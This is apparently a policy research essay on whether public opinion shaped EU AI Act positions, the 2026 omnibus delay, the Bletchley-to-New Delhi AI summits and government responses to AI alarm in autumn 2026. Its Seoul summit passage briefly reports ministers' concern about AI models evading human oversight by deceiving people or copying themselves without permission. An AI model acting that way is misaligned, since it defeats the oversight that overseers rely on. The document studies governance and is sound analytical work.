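Changes over time also suggest that public attitudes did not drive national positions. In December 2022 all 27 governments accepted a Council text that covered general-purpose AI. Less than a year later three of them rejected statutory duties for the underlying models, which several observers called a U-turn. Between those two events, Ipsos found that people around the world were becoming more nervous about AI. If the three governments had been following their voters, they would probably have moved towards stricter rules.

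### The case that opinion mattered

Public opinion was most likely to influence the Act through the Parliament. Voters elect its members directly, the next election was six months away, and the Parliament strengthened its position on foundation models while ChatGPT had people talking about AI. Culpepper's research suggests that business loses some of its advantage when the public pays attention to an issue. ChatGPT could have had this effect on the Act, which only three in ten people had heard of two years earlier. The Parliament then resisted the three largest member states, and the final text was closer to its demands than to theirs.

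Broad public support for regulation may also have made governments unwilling to be blamed for the Act's failure. By February 2024, each could see that a "no" vote might block a law that most Europeans probably wanted in some form. This would help explain why every government approved the text even though several disliked it.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence. Members of the Parliament spoke of risks and of fairness to the smaller companies that build on large models. ChatGPT alarmed legislators as well as voters, so legislators could have been reacting to the technology rather than to public opinion. No comparable national polls from 2023 show how much weight voters in different member states gave to AI.

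The Parliament's firmness doesn't help explain *national* positions either. Voss, a German, rejected the German government's proposal. Brando Benifei, an Italian and one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, wanted it to cover foundation models, while Italy's government was trying to remove them from the text. Voss and Wissing represented the same public, as did Benifei and the government in Rome, but they belonged to different parties and worked in different institutions.

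Voters may also have influenced Germany's position through coalition politics in Berlin. Franchino and colleagues found that governing parties become more responsive when they risk losing their place in the party system, and the FDP was polling close to the 5% it needed to stay in the German parliament. Wissing may have hoped to please the party's business-minded supporters by resisting regulation, but German opinion as a whole favoured AI laws. The coalition partners who isolated him may also have had voters in mind, or they may simply not have wanted Germany to wreck the law.

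### The case that industry and security interests decided

The evidence for industry's influence is more direct. Mistral employed a former minister, and the president of France argued publicly for exemptions that would help the company. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog both attribute the three governments' position to pressure from domestic AI companies. American firms wanted much the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes large technology companies lobbying against the regulation of foundation models, though the organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying.

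The paper supports this account. It refers to innovation, competition, administrative burdens and the "global race of AI". It mentions citizens once, as people the Act will protect and reassure. Neither the paper nor the statements by Wissing and Brantner cite a survey or mention voters. A government that believed the public supported lighter rules would have had good reason to say so.

On biometric surveillance, interior ministries represented security interests directly. The French Interior Ministry's support for the police exceptions was a factor in France's final decision to back the Act, and French ministers did not need to cite public support for police use of AI to achieve this.

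Industry interests don't explain Italy's position well, because Italy signed the paper without having a company like Mistral or Aleph Alpha. It may have preferred lighter regulation in general or wanted to stand with France and Germany. Haziyev gives an institutional explanation, arguing that France's centralised state and desire for strategic autonomy led it to promote national champions, while Germany's federal structure and debates on ethics made it more cautious about risk. The thesis relies on legislative texts, national strategies and public statements, which show how governments justified their positions but not what ministers said in private. It also doesn't test public opinion as a competing explanation.

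Industry influence does not explain the outcome either. Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted the same things in February 2024 as in November 2023, but by February their governments had accepted binding rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament would not agree to an Act without such rules, Germany's coalition would not let Wissing hold out, and France could not find enough allies. The companies had persuaded three governments to take their side, which weakened the text but did not remove the rules.

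## Did public opinion matter when the EU reopened the AI Act?

In June 2026, before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems had taken effect, the EU adopted a law that delayed them by 12 to 16 months. The previous autumn, majorities in seven member states had told YouGov that effective regulation of AI mattered more than encouraging its development. The delay seems to go against public opinion, although pollsters had asked about regulation in general, not about when the rules should start.

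### Why governments asked for a delay

The case for lighter rules was economic. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that heavy regulation can handicap EU companies against foreign rivals. The argument is that accumulating rules raise compliance costs and keep new firms out of a market, as Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution".

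Preparations for applying the AI Act were also incomplete. A company can show that its hiring software, for example, meets the high-risk rules by following harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2025 those bodies had not finished the standards, and several governments had not appointed the authorities that would check compliance.

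Poland was among the first governments to act. Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which backed the idea, wrote on 6 June 2025 that Poland would formally propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to ministers that day. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* that the idea was also gaining support in the Czech Republic and Germany. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had already said that the EU must not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late.

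Later that month the office of Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, confirmed that he would raise the idea of a pause with other EU leaders (Privacy Daily, *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025). Kristersson called the rules "confusing" and warned that Europe could fall behind technologically (Biometric Update, *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*). According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalírek wanted breathing space for companies, and Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported streamlining. Governments were still divided that September, when Denmark, then chairing the Council, asked them whether delayed standards could justify a pause (Agence Europe, *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*).

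CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also called for a suspension in June 2025. Dozens of start-ups and investors then made the same request in a letter. Its initiator, the Swedish founder Johannes Schildt, began drafting it shortly after Kristersson spoke, according to the news site Sifted.

American pressure is harder to tie to the AI Act. The US government's complaint about "non-tariff barriers" concerned two other EU laws, on online platforms and digital markets. But *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes threats of high tariffs over EU digital rules. It puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at €151 million a year, up by a third in two years. Reuters's *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*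 (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) linked the delay to pushback from big technology companies.

### What the omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once). Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, and to systems built into products after twelve months, with a final deadline for each.

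The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI, and to stop requiring them to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. It estimated total savings of up to €429.5 million a year. Ending the training duty accounted for €222.75 million of that, and the delay for between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

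| Rule | Start date in the 2024 Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards are ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards are ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
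| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | Six months later | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

A government could be lenient on one change and strict on another. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes 226 pages of governments' comments from February 2026. Only France wanted to abolish the registration duty, but like Belgium, Malta and Spain, it wanted companies to stay responsible for training. Only Sweden fully supported the Commission's plan to let more companies process sensitive personal data to find bias in their systems. Greece proposed applying the rules to all high-risk systems from December 2027, and the Czech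 Republic proposed August 2028.

Agence Europe lists Denmark, Germany, Finland and Bulgaria as favouring "the original timetable". For Denmark at least, this can hardly mean August 2026, because two weeks later its officials wrote that a "targeted extension of deadlines" should remain the main aim (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026).

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It replaced the Commission's flexible dates with fixed ones, restored a simpler registration duty and added the ban on sexual images. Five days later, the Parliament's two lead committees backed a similar position by 101 votes to 9. The two members leading the Parliament's work, Arba Kokalari from Kristersson's party and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, had both accepted a delay in principle the year before. McNamara had called a delay "acceptable" within limits,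 according to IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025).

Negotiators reached a deal in early May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

The omnibus kept the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the part of the Act that deals most directly with advanced AI risk. ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would still begin full enforcement in August 2026. The new law also clarified the Office's powers over AI systems whose developer makes the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. So when von der Leyen spoke in favour of slowing AI development that September, governments had loosened rules on uses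 such as hiring and lending, but not those on frontier models.

Critics disagreed about how much had changed. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, described a rollback of safeguards and urged the Parliament to reject the deal. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

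### What pollsters asked

The poll closest to the dispute is YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, which YouGov ran to launch its own monthly survey. In France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, between 55% and 73% said it was more important for governments to put "effective regulations" in place than to encourage AI's development. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reported the results two weeks before the Commission's proposal.

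Supporters of the delay could agree with that majority. They argued that rules without standards would not be effective, and the question didn't cover when regulation should begin.

Campaign groups paid for most of the other polls. In July 2025 YouGov surveyed France, Germany and Spain for People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe. Only 7% to 9% thought the EU enforced its rules on large technology companies too strictly (Euronews, *Europeans want tougher EU enforcement of Big Tech*, 2025). About two-thirds wanted Europe to enforce its laws on these companies even if this damaged relations with Trump, and 13% to 14% did not (People vs. Big Tech, *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance*, 2025). This is good evidence that few people wanted to give way to Washington, although the survey accompanied a debate about platform laws, not the AI Act.

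The German polling company forsa interviewed 1,002 people on 5 and 6 May 2026, as negotiators were closing the deal. *Einschätzungen zur Kontrolle und Regulierung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Campact, reports that 92% wanted stricter control and punishment of large technology companies that fail to delete AI-manipulated content. The near-unanimity is unsurprising because the question described a vivid harm and mentioned no drawbacks of stricter control. The omnibus also added a ban in this area.

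YouGov's most recent poll for People vs Big Tech came too late to affect the AI law. In November 2026, between 73% and 87% of people in six EU countries opposed companies training AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later. Palstra (2026), in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, uses this result to argue against a separate proposal in the same package to amend data protection law. Ava Lee, the director of People vs Big Tech, told members of the Parliament to oppose that proposal if they "want to keep their voters on side".

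None of these polls asked whether the EU should postpone the high-risk rules. The answers would probably have depended heavily on the reason the question gave for a delay. Respondents have a good reason to accept one if they hear that the technical standards are unfinished, and a good reason to refuse if they hear that Amazon and Google asked for it.

### Did opinion leave a mark?

Pollsters had measured Europeans' general support for AI laws years before Poland and Sweden called for a delay, but nobody had measured opinion on the delay itself when governments took their positions. YouGov did not ask people to choose between regulation and development until months after that call.

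The pattern looks more promising at first. The table compares approval of AI in the June 2021 survey of eight countries with Parliament's final vote. The national vote figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Country | Approved of AI, June 2021 | Members voting for the omnibus | Members abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
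| France | Under 50% | 10% | 78% |
| Italy | Under 80% | 50% | 44% |
| Germany | Under 80% | 73% | 14% |
| Spain | Almost 80% | 73% | 18% |
| Romania | Almost 80% | 74% | 26% |

Members of the European Parliament from the country with the public wariest of AI gave the omnibus the least support, and most members from the two countries with the keenest publics voted for it. Party explains much of this pattern better than public opinion does. Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from the three groups to the right of the centre-right European People's Party, including Patriots for Europe, which France's National Rally belongs to. In the European People's Party, 99% voted in favour.

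Party doesn't fully explain the vote, because Grégory Allione of Macron's party also abstained. But an abstention doesn't show whether a member found the text too loose or too strict, and the French government had asked for looser registration rules. Poland's government had proposed delaying the Act's deadlines, yet only 57% of Polish members voted for the resulting text.

The documents hardly mention voters. Seven governments opened their February comments with general remarks, and none mentioned polls or voters. Ireland wanted fixed dates for legal certainty, and Finland wanted companies to have enough notice. The Council's announcement of the final law cites Draghi's report but no survey, and the Parliament's announcement presents the changes as help for companies. Campaign groups, by contrast, used polls.

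Citizens could comment directly once, in the Commission's consultation of autumn 2025. Business representatives asked for later dates, campaign groups and individual citizens disputed the need for them, and the Commission proposed the delay. As with the Commission's 2020 consultation, the replies show that some citizens objected but not how many people shared their view.

Business lobbying and unfinished standards can explain the changes without public opinion. CCIA Europe asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law contains exactly those dates. Lobbying may have contributed, but governments also had their own reasons to prefer fixed dates, and the Commission's proposal already included these dates as final deadlines. Business influenced the law but did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe sought a year's grace period for marking AI-generated content and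 got four months. Machinery makers won an exemption from direct application of the Act, while makers of medical devices and toys got only a mechanism for removing overlaps case by case. Unfinished standards would have been a reason for delay even without lobbying.

Public opinion may have mattered most for the ban on sexual images. Spain proposed it, and Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, while Finland worried that any new ban would slow the law down. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, cited the ban in arguing that technological progress must go together with protecting fundamental values. Governments that were relaxing rules for companies had an obvious interest in a measure that almost every voter would welcome, but no published document shows that this was their motive.

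### Against the public, or without it?

Supporters of simplification say it serves what citizens want, because people want rules that work. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* says a delay could help by giving the AI Office time to hire inspectors, experts time to finish the standards and governments time to set up their authorities, but would be credible only if it required visible progress on all three. In the EU's 2026 Digital Decade survey, 82% of respondents wanted to depend less on technology from outside Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. Supporters can point to this result too, because lower costs might help European firms compete.

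The argument is reasonable for the delay and weaker for the rest of the Commission's proposal. Just over half of the savings would have come from ending the training duty, which had nothing to do with missing standards. The Council and the Parliament both restored some of what the Commission wanted to remove, which made the defence easier. The competitiveness argument also relied on a worry that many Europeans don't share. Pereira and Yilmaz report that people in the EU tend to think the EU already competes with American companies on AI.

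Few voters probably had a view on the dates. Few people in the 2021 survey had heard of the proposed Act, and Estonian officials complained that part of the omnibus's preamble was hard to follow for anyone who had not worked on implementing the law. Culpepper found that business does best under these conditions. Governments went against a broad preference for regulation, but the delay carried little electoral risk because voters were not following the question.

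The proposal on personal data will be a better test of this explanation, because people can understand a company using their photos without permission much more easily than a compliance date, and pollsters have asked about it directly before the vote. The Parliament's committees expect to decide in 2027.

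## Did public attitudes shape the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi?

At the first AI summit, in November 2023, governments warned of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. At the fourth, in February 2026, they endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the word "safety". Ipsos found public attitudes to AI almost unchanged after 2023, and Pew found slightly more concern in 2026 than in 2025. If governments had been following public opinion, they would probably have kept the warnings.

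### What governments agreed at each summit

Britain capped attendance at the first summit at about 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, and the EU joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier AI posed substantial risks, both from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They promised to identify risks together, support research and develop safety policies that could differ from country to country, but did not promise to limit what companies could build.

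The next day, ten of those countries and the EU met leading AI companies and issued a narrower statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), without China or India. France, Germany and Italy endorsed both texts, and about two weeks later they circulated their paper against binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act.

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit in May 2024. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met by video and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* described the agreement on innovation and inclusiveness, in addition to safety, as the biggest achievement.

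A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the most specific text on advanced AI risk from any of the four summits, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised severe risks from models that might help terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or that might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended the session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

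The proposals don't appear in the Paris statement of February 2025, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said that the benefits of AI depended on "Trust and Safety". They wrote mainly about access to AI, energy use, jobs and the needs of developing countries, and didn't mention thresholds or loss of control. CSIS reports that many companies had kept the safety commitments they made in Seoul, but none presented its safety framework in Paris. Participants discussed loss of control at side events.

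In New Delhi a year later, governments replaced "safe" with "secure, trustworthy and robust". *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Endorsements rose from 88 to 91 within days, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). Russia and Iran were among the endorsers.

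For comparison, the table includes the first binding international treaty on AI, which came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024.

| Text | Who joined | What it covers on advanced AI risk | US | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, misuse, problems of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
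| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support for AI safety institutes, duties of frontier developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds for severe risk, evasion of human oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The US, Britain and the EU among the first signatories | Nothing specific | Yes | Yes | No |
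| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing specific | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | General references to security | Yes | Yes | Yes |

States that ratify the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They don't have to apply it to national security, and they have some choice in how they apply it to private companies. Governments were willing to accept binding duties on discrimination and privacy, which are closer to what people mean when they say they worry about AI in general, but their promises on catastrophic risk stayed voluntary.

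### The two refusals in Paris

The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened. Reuters reported that the administration did not immediately explain why it wouldn't sign the summit's statement. According to CSIS, the administration reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and criticised "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

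The British government gave a different reason. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions AI raised for national security. On its face, the objection was that the statement was too weak. The same letter restated the government's ambition to bring forward AI legislation.

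Many people doubted the British government's explanation for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. Downing Street denied following the United States.

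Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and on sustainability. The sustainability agreement supports the denial that Britain was only copying Washington, because the environment was one of the subjects the Americans reportedly disliked.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration counts against its official explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The declaration has no more practical detail on global governance than the Paris statement and doesn't mention national security, so the reasons Britain gave in 2025 would have justified another refusal in 2026. The United States also endorsed the declaration, and the two governments made the same choice on all six texts in the table. The matching choices could reflect shared interests or, in New Delhi, a wish to please the Indian hosts, but Britain's official explanation can't account for them.

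Public worry doesn't explain why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris. Australians, Canadians, Irish people and New Zealanders are about as nervous about AI as Britons and Americans, and all four of their governments signed. So did all 27 EU governments, although Greeks are far more worried than Hungarians. On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, those governments had voted unanimously for the EU's own endorsement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The American position changed under a new president. Joe Biden's administration had joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts and signed the convention, and American opinion on AI did not shift between September 2024 and February 2025 in a way that would explain the reversal.

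A government may also refuse to sign a declaration because it finds the text too weak, so a refusal alone does not show that it wants fewer restrictions. If a declaration sits at 4 on a ten-point scale of strictness, and governments sign any text within three points of what they want, those that want anything from 1 to 7 will sign. A government that wants 0 will refuse, as will one that wants 8. The Future of Life Institute, which wants tight limits on advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was vague and unambitious. A government that took this advice would have been missing from the list of signatories, as the United States was.

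The scale is based on the assumption that strictness was the main issue, which may not have been true in Paris. Governments could sign the summit statement without accepting restrictions on any developer. Keir Starmer's government had signed the binding convention five months before it turned down the non-binding statement.

Signatures are no better as a measure. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*), but the United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. The wording probably helped too, because the New Delhi text doesn't mention diversity, climate change or global governance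 and promises to respect national sovereignty.

### The hosts' publics and the hosts' industries

The AI summits do not appear to have moved away from safety because they moved to countries where people like AI more. In Pew's 2025 figures, a third or more of people in Britain and France were mainly concerned about AI, compared with fewer than a fifth in South Korea and India. If public worry had set the agenda, the summits in Britain and France would have dealt most with advanced AI risk. The summits in Britain and South Korea did instead, so public worry predicts the focus of the four summits no better than chance.

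South Korea is the clearest exception. The ministers who met in Seoul wrote the most detailed passage on loss of control, and President Yoon Suk-yeol used the summit to promote a Korean AI safety institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*.

The theory fits the summits better if co-chairs count as hosts. Britain hosted Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, the two summits that concentrated on safety, while India co-chaired Paris and hosted New Delhi, the two that did not. But Britain's position changed while its public stayed wary. A Conservative government made safety the subject of the Bletchley summit. Its Labour successor refused to sign the Paris declaration and days later renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

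The agenda changed partly because more countries took part. The Paris summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, many from places where access to AI is a more pressing problem than frontier AI. Brookings attributes the shift towards adoption to a widespread desire to share in AI and a fear of being excluded from it. Adding countries can shift an agenda, as it can shift a cross-country median, even if no country's views change.

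But governments that had attended the summits from early on also changed course. Of the 27 countries whose ministers promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds, 21 signed the Paris statement, which contains no thresholds, and 25 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Lasting differences between their publics can't explain this change, and neither can the small shifts in opinion since 2023, which were, if anything, towards more worry.

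The hosts' industrial ambitions fit the change better. The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presented France as a global leader in AI before it described the summit. It listed more than 1,000 start-ups, foreign laboratories and ample low-carbon electricity for data centres. It also named Mistral, whose interests the French government had defended in the AI Act negotiations, as a champion. President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

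India also used its summit to attract money and present itself as a leader. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) puts the infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion. An agency report in The Week (2026) describes India as widening the discussion from frontier risks to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. Brookings considered the event more of a trade show than a policy conference.

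France's turn away from safety cannot have been a response to Trump's return to power. The ministers in Seoul were already calling the French event the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before the American election. American pressure may still have affected the final text in Paris, and may have affected the New Delhi text more.

Industrial strategy works best as an explanation for the summits in France and India, where the organisers' own documents and announcements emphasised industry. It is less convincing for the earlier summits, because Britain and South Korea also wanted AI investment but put safety first. Safety could be seen as an industrial strategy for Britain, since Twycross wrote of making the country one of the world's leaders in AI security. But an explanation that fits both a meeting on catastrophic risk and an investment fair is hard to disprove.

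Some people wanted a broader agenda for reasons unrelated to business. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green wrote in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that the summit had failed to find a shared direction on regulation, but they welcomed its move away from the earlier focus on AI safety.

### Whom the organisers consulted

The case for public influence is already weak on two parts of the four-part test, pattern and rival explanations. It is also weak on timing, because three of the four summits took place before Pew published its 25-country comparison. The remaining part is whether the summit preparations show any trace of public opinion.

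There is little evidence that public attitudes shaped the Bletchley summit. The UK government told Parliament that it had gathered "feedback and insights from hundreds of UK stakeholders" beforehand. Stakeholders are usually organisations and specialists, so their views are a poor guide to the public's, as were the responses to the EU's consultations on the AI Act.

Paris has the best evidence. Between 16 September and 4 November 2024, the French organisers' partners ran an online consultation, and the results appear in *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). It worked as follows:

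1. Anyone could propose an idea in answer to the question in the report's title. People submitted 575 proposals, and the organisers accepted 502.
2. Participants voted for or against the proposals, or marked themselves neutral. The 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, about ten each.
3. Analysts grouped similar proposals, and separated those with more than 60% of votes in favour from those that divided people.
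4. The organisers planned to pass the results to the summit's working groups.

Participants chose to take part, so the results can't show what the French public as a whole thought. The question also invited ideas for using AI well, so anyone who wanted slower development had to raise the subject unprompted, as some did. One popular idea, drawn from 34 proposals, was to monitor the expansion of AI and define its role in society, which included keeping it under human control. Another 14 proposals called for an end to the use of AI, which divided voters.

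The Future Society, one of the partners, called this the first consultation this extensive for a global AI summit. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, referred to the respondents in the press kit, writing that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. This is the closest any summit organiser came to citing the public as a reason for the agenda.

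The final statement resembles parts of the consultation. Participants wanted to limit AI's environmental impact and prepare for its effects on jobs, and the governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories on employment. The statement omits human control, the idea popular with participants that was closest to advanced AI risk. But the summit's name and emphasis on action were already set four months before the consultation opened. Any influence the consultation had was on subjects the organisers had already chosen.

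Participants also backed common global rules and regular scientific reports on AI, like those on climate change. The governments reaffirmed their support for a UN scientific panel on AI, but they had already agreed to that panel in the UN's Global Digital Compact, so their support doesn't show that the consultation influenced them.

India involved far more people, but mostly as an audience. About 300,000 attended, and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, described opening the summit to the public as an effort to democratise it, according to Brookings. Outlook Business reports that 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, a world record. The pledges gave the government no information about which rules the students wanted.

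Some speakers at the summits treated public attitudes as a problem for governments to solve. In Paris, Macron said that regulation was needed for trust in AI, DW reported. In New Delhi, Kratsios named a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on American adoption and promised a national framework to protect children, workers and communities. He also complained that international forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear" and said that hope must replace it. Officials who see distrust as an obstacle to adoption have a reason to offer the public some protection, but also to leave frightening subjects out of a declaration.

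## Did governments follow public opinion when alarm rose in autumn 2026?

Company leaders and researchers acted first in autumn 2026. Governments responded within days, before most polls appeared. Ursula von der Leyen backed slower development of frontier AI eight days after a researcher's resignation set off the alarm. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, refused a pause, although Americans were at least as afraid of AI as Europeans. By the end of November, six countries had signed a declaration in Paris and Britain had proposed a new international agreement, but none of these steps limited how fast any company could work.

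| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and publishes a warning |
| 11 to 16 September | Pollsters interview Germans about a pause, and Americans about extinction and safety |
| 12 September | Leaders of four AI developers support a slower pace |
| 13 September | Johnson rejects a moratorium |
| 16 September | Von der Leyen proposes to help the industry "pace the frontier" |
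| 18 September | American poll results reach the press |
| Late September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call |
| November | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposes a "Manchester Compact" |

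### From a resignation to a speech

Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X about unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

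Four days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging rival developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted the companies to seek an antitrust exemption in Washington, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would probably need one, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

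Public First began its American interviews on extinction the next day. All respondents could already have heard AI developers argue for slowing down, so the results partly measure the developers' influence on public opinion.

### Where a change can be measured

Few pollsters asked the same public the same question before and after 8 September, and only such polls can show that alarm rose.

| Country | Before | After | Can the change be measured? |
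|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Quinnipiac, March: will AI do you more harm than good day to day? | Quinnipiac, September: same question | Yes, and it was small |
| Britain | YouGov, earlier polls on worry about AI | YouGov, the week of the warnings | Yes, and worry rose |
| France, Canada and Germany | Public First, June: will AI make society better or worse? | Public First, September: how great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | No, the questions differ |
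| China | Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025: what should AI rules be for? | No comparable poll | No |

Even the British rise is hard to date. Worry may have been growing since the spring, in which case YouGov would have found an increase in September even if Coxon had not resigned. Pew's 2026 survey, which ended before the warnings, is the widest baseline, but Pew would have to repeat its questions to show what changed in the autumn.

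YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period in the US. The share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of September, but it matters for what followed, because Democratic politicians had seen their supporters grow much more worried and Republican politicians had not.

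### What von der Leyen offered

The proposal was modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the main frontier developers together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. The Commission also promised to keep working with other governments on model testing, verification and early warning.

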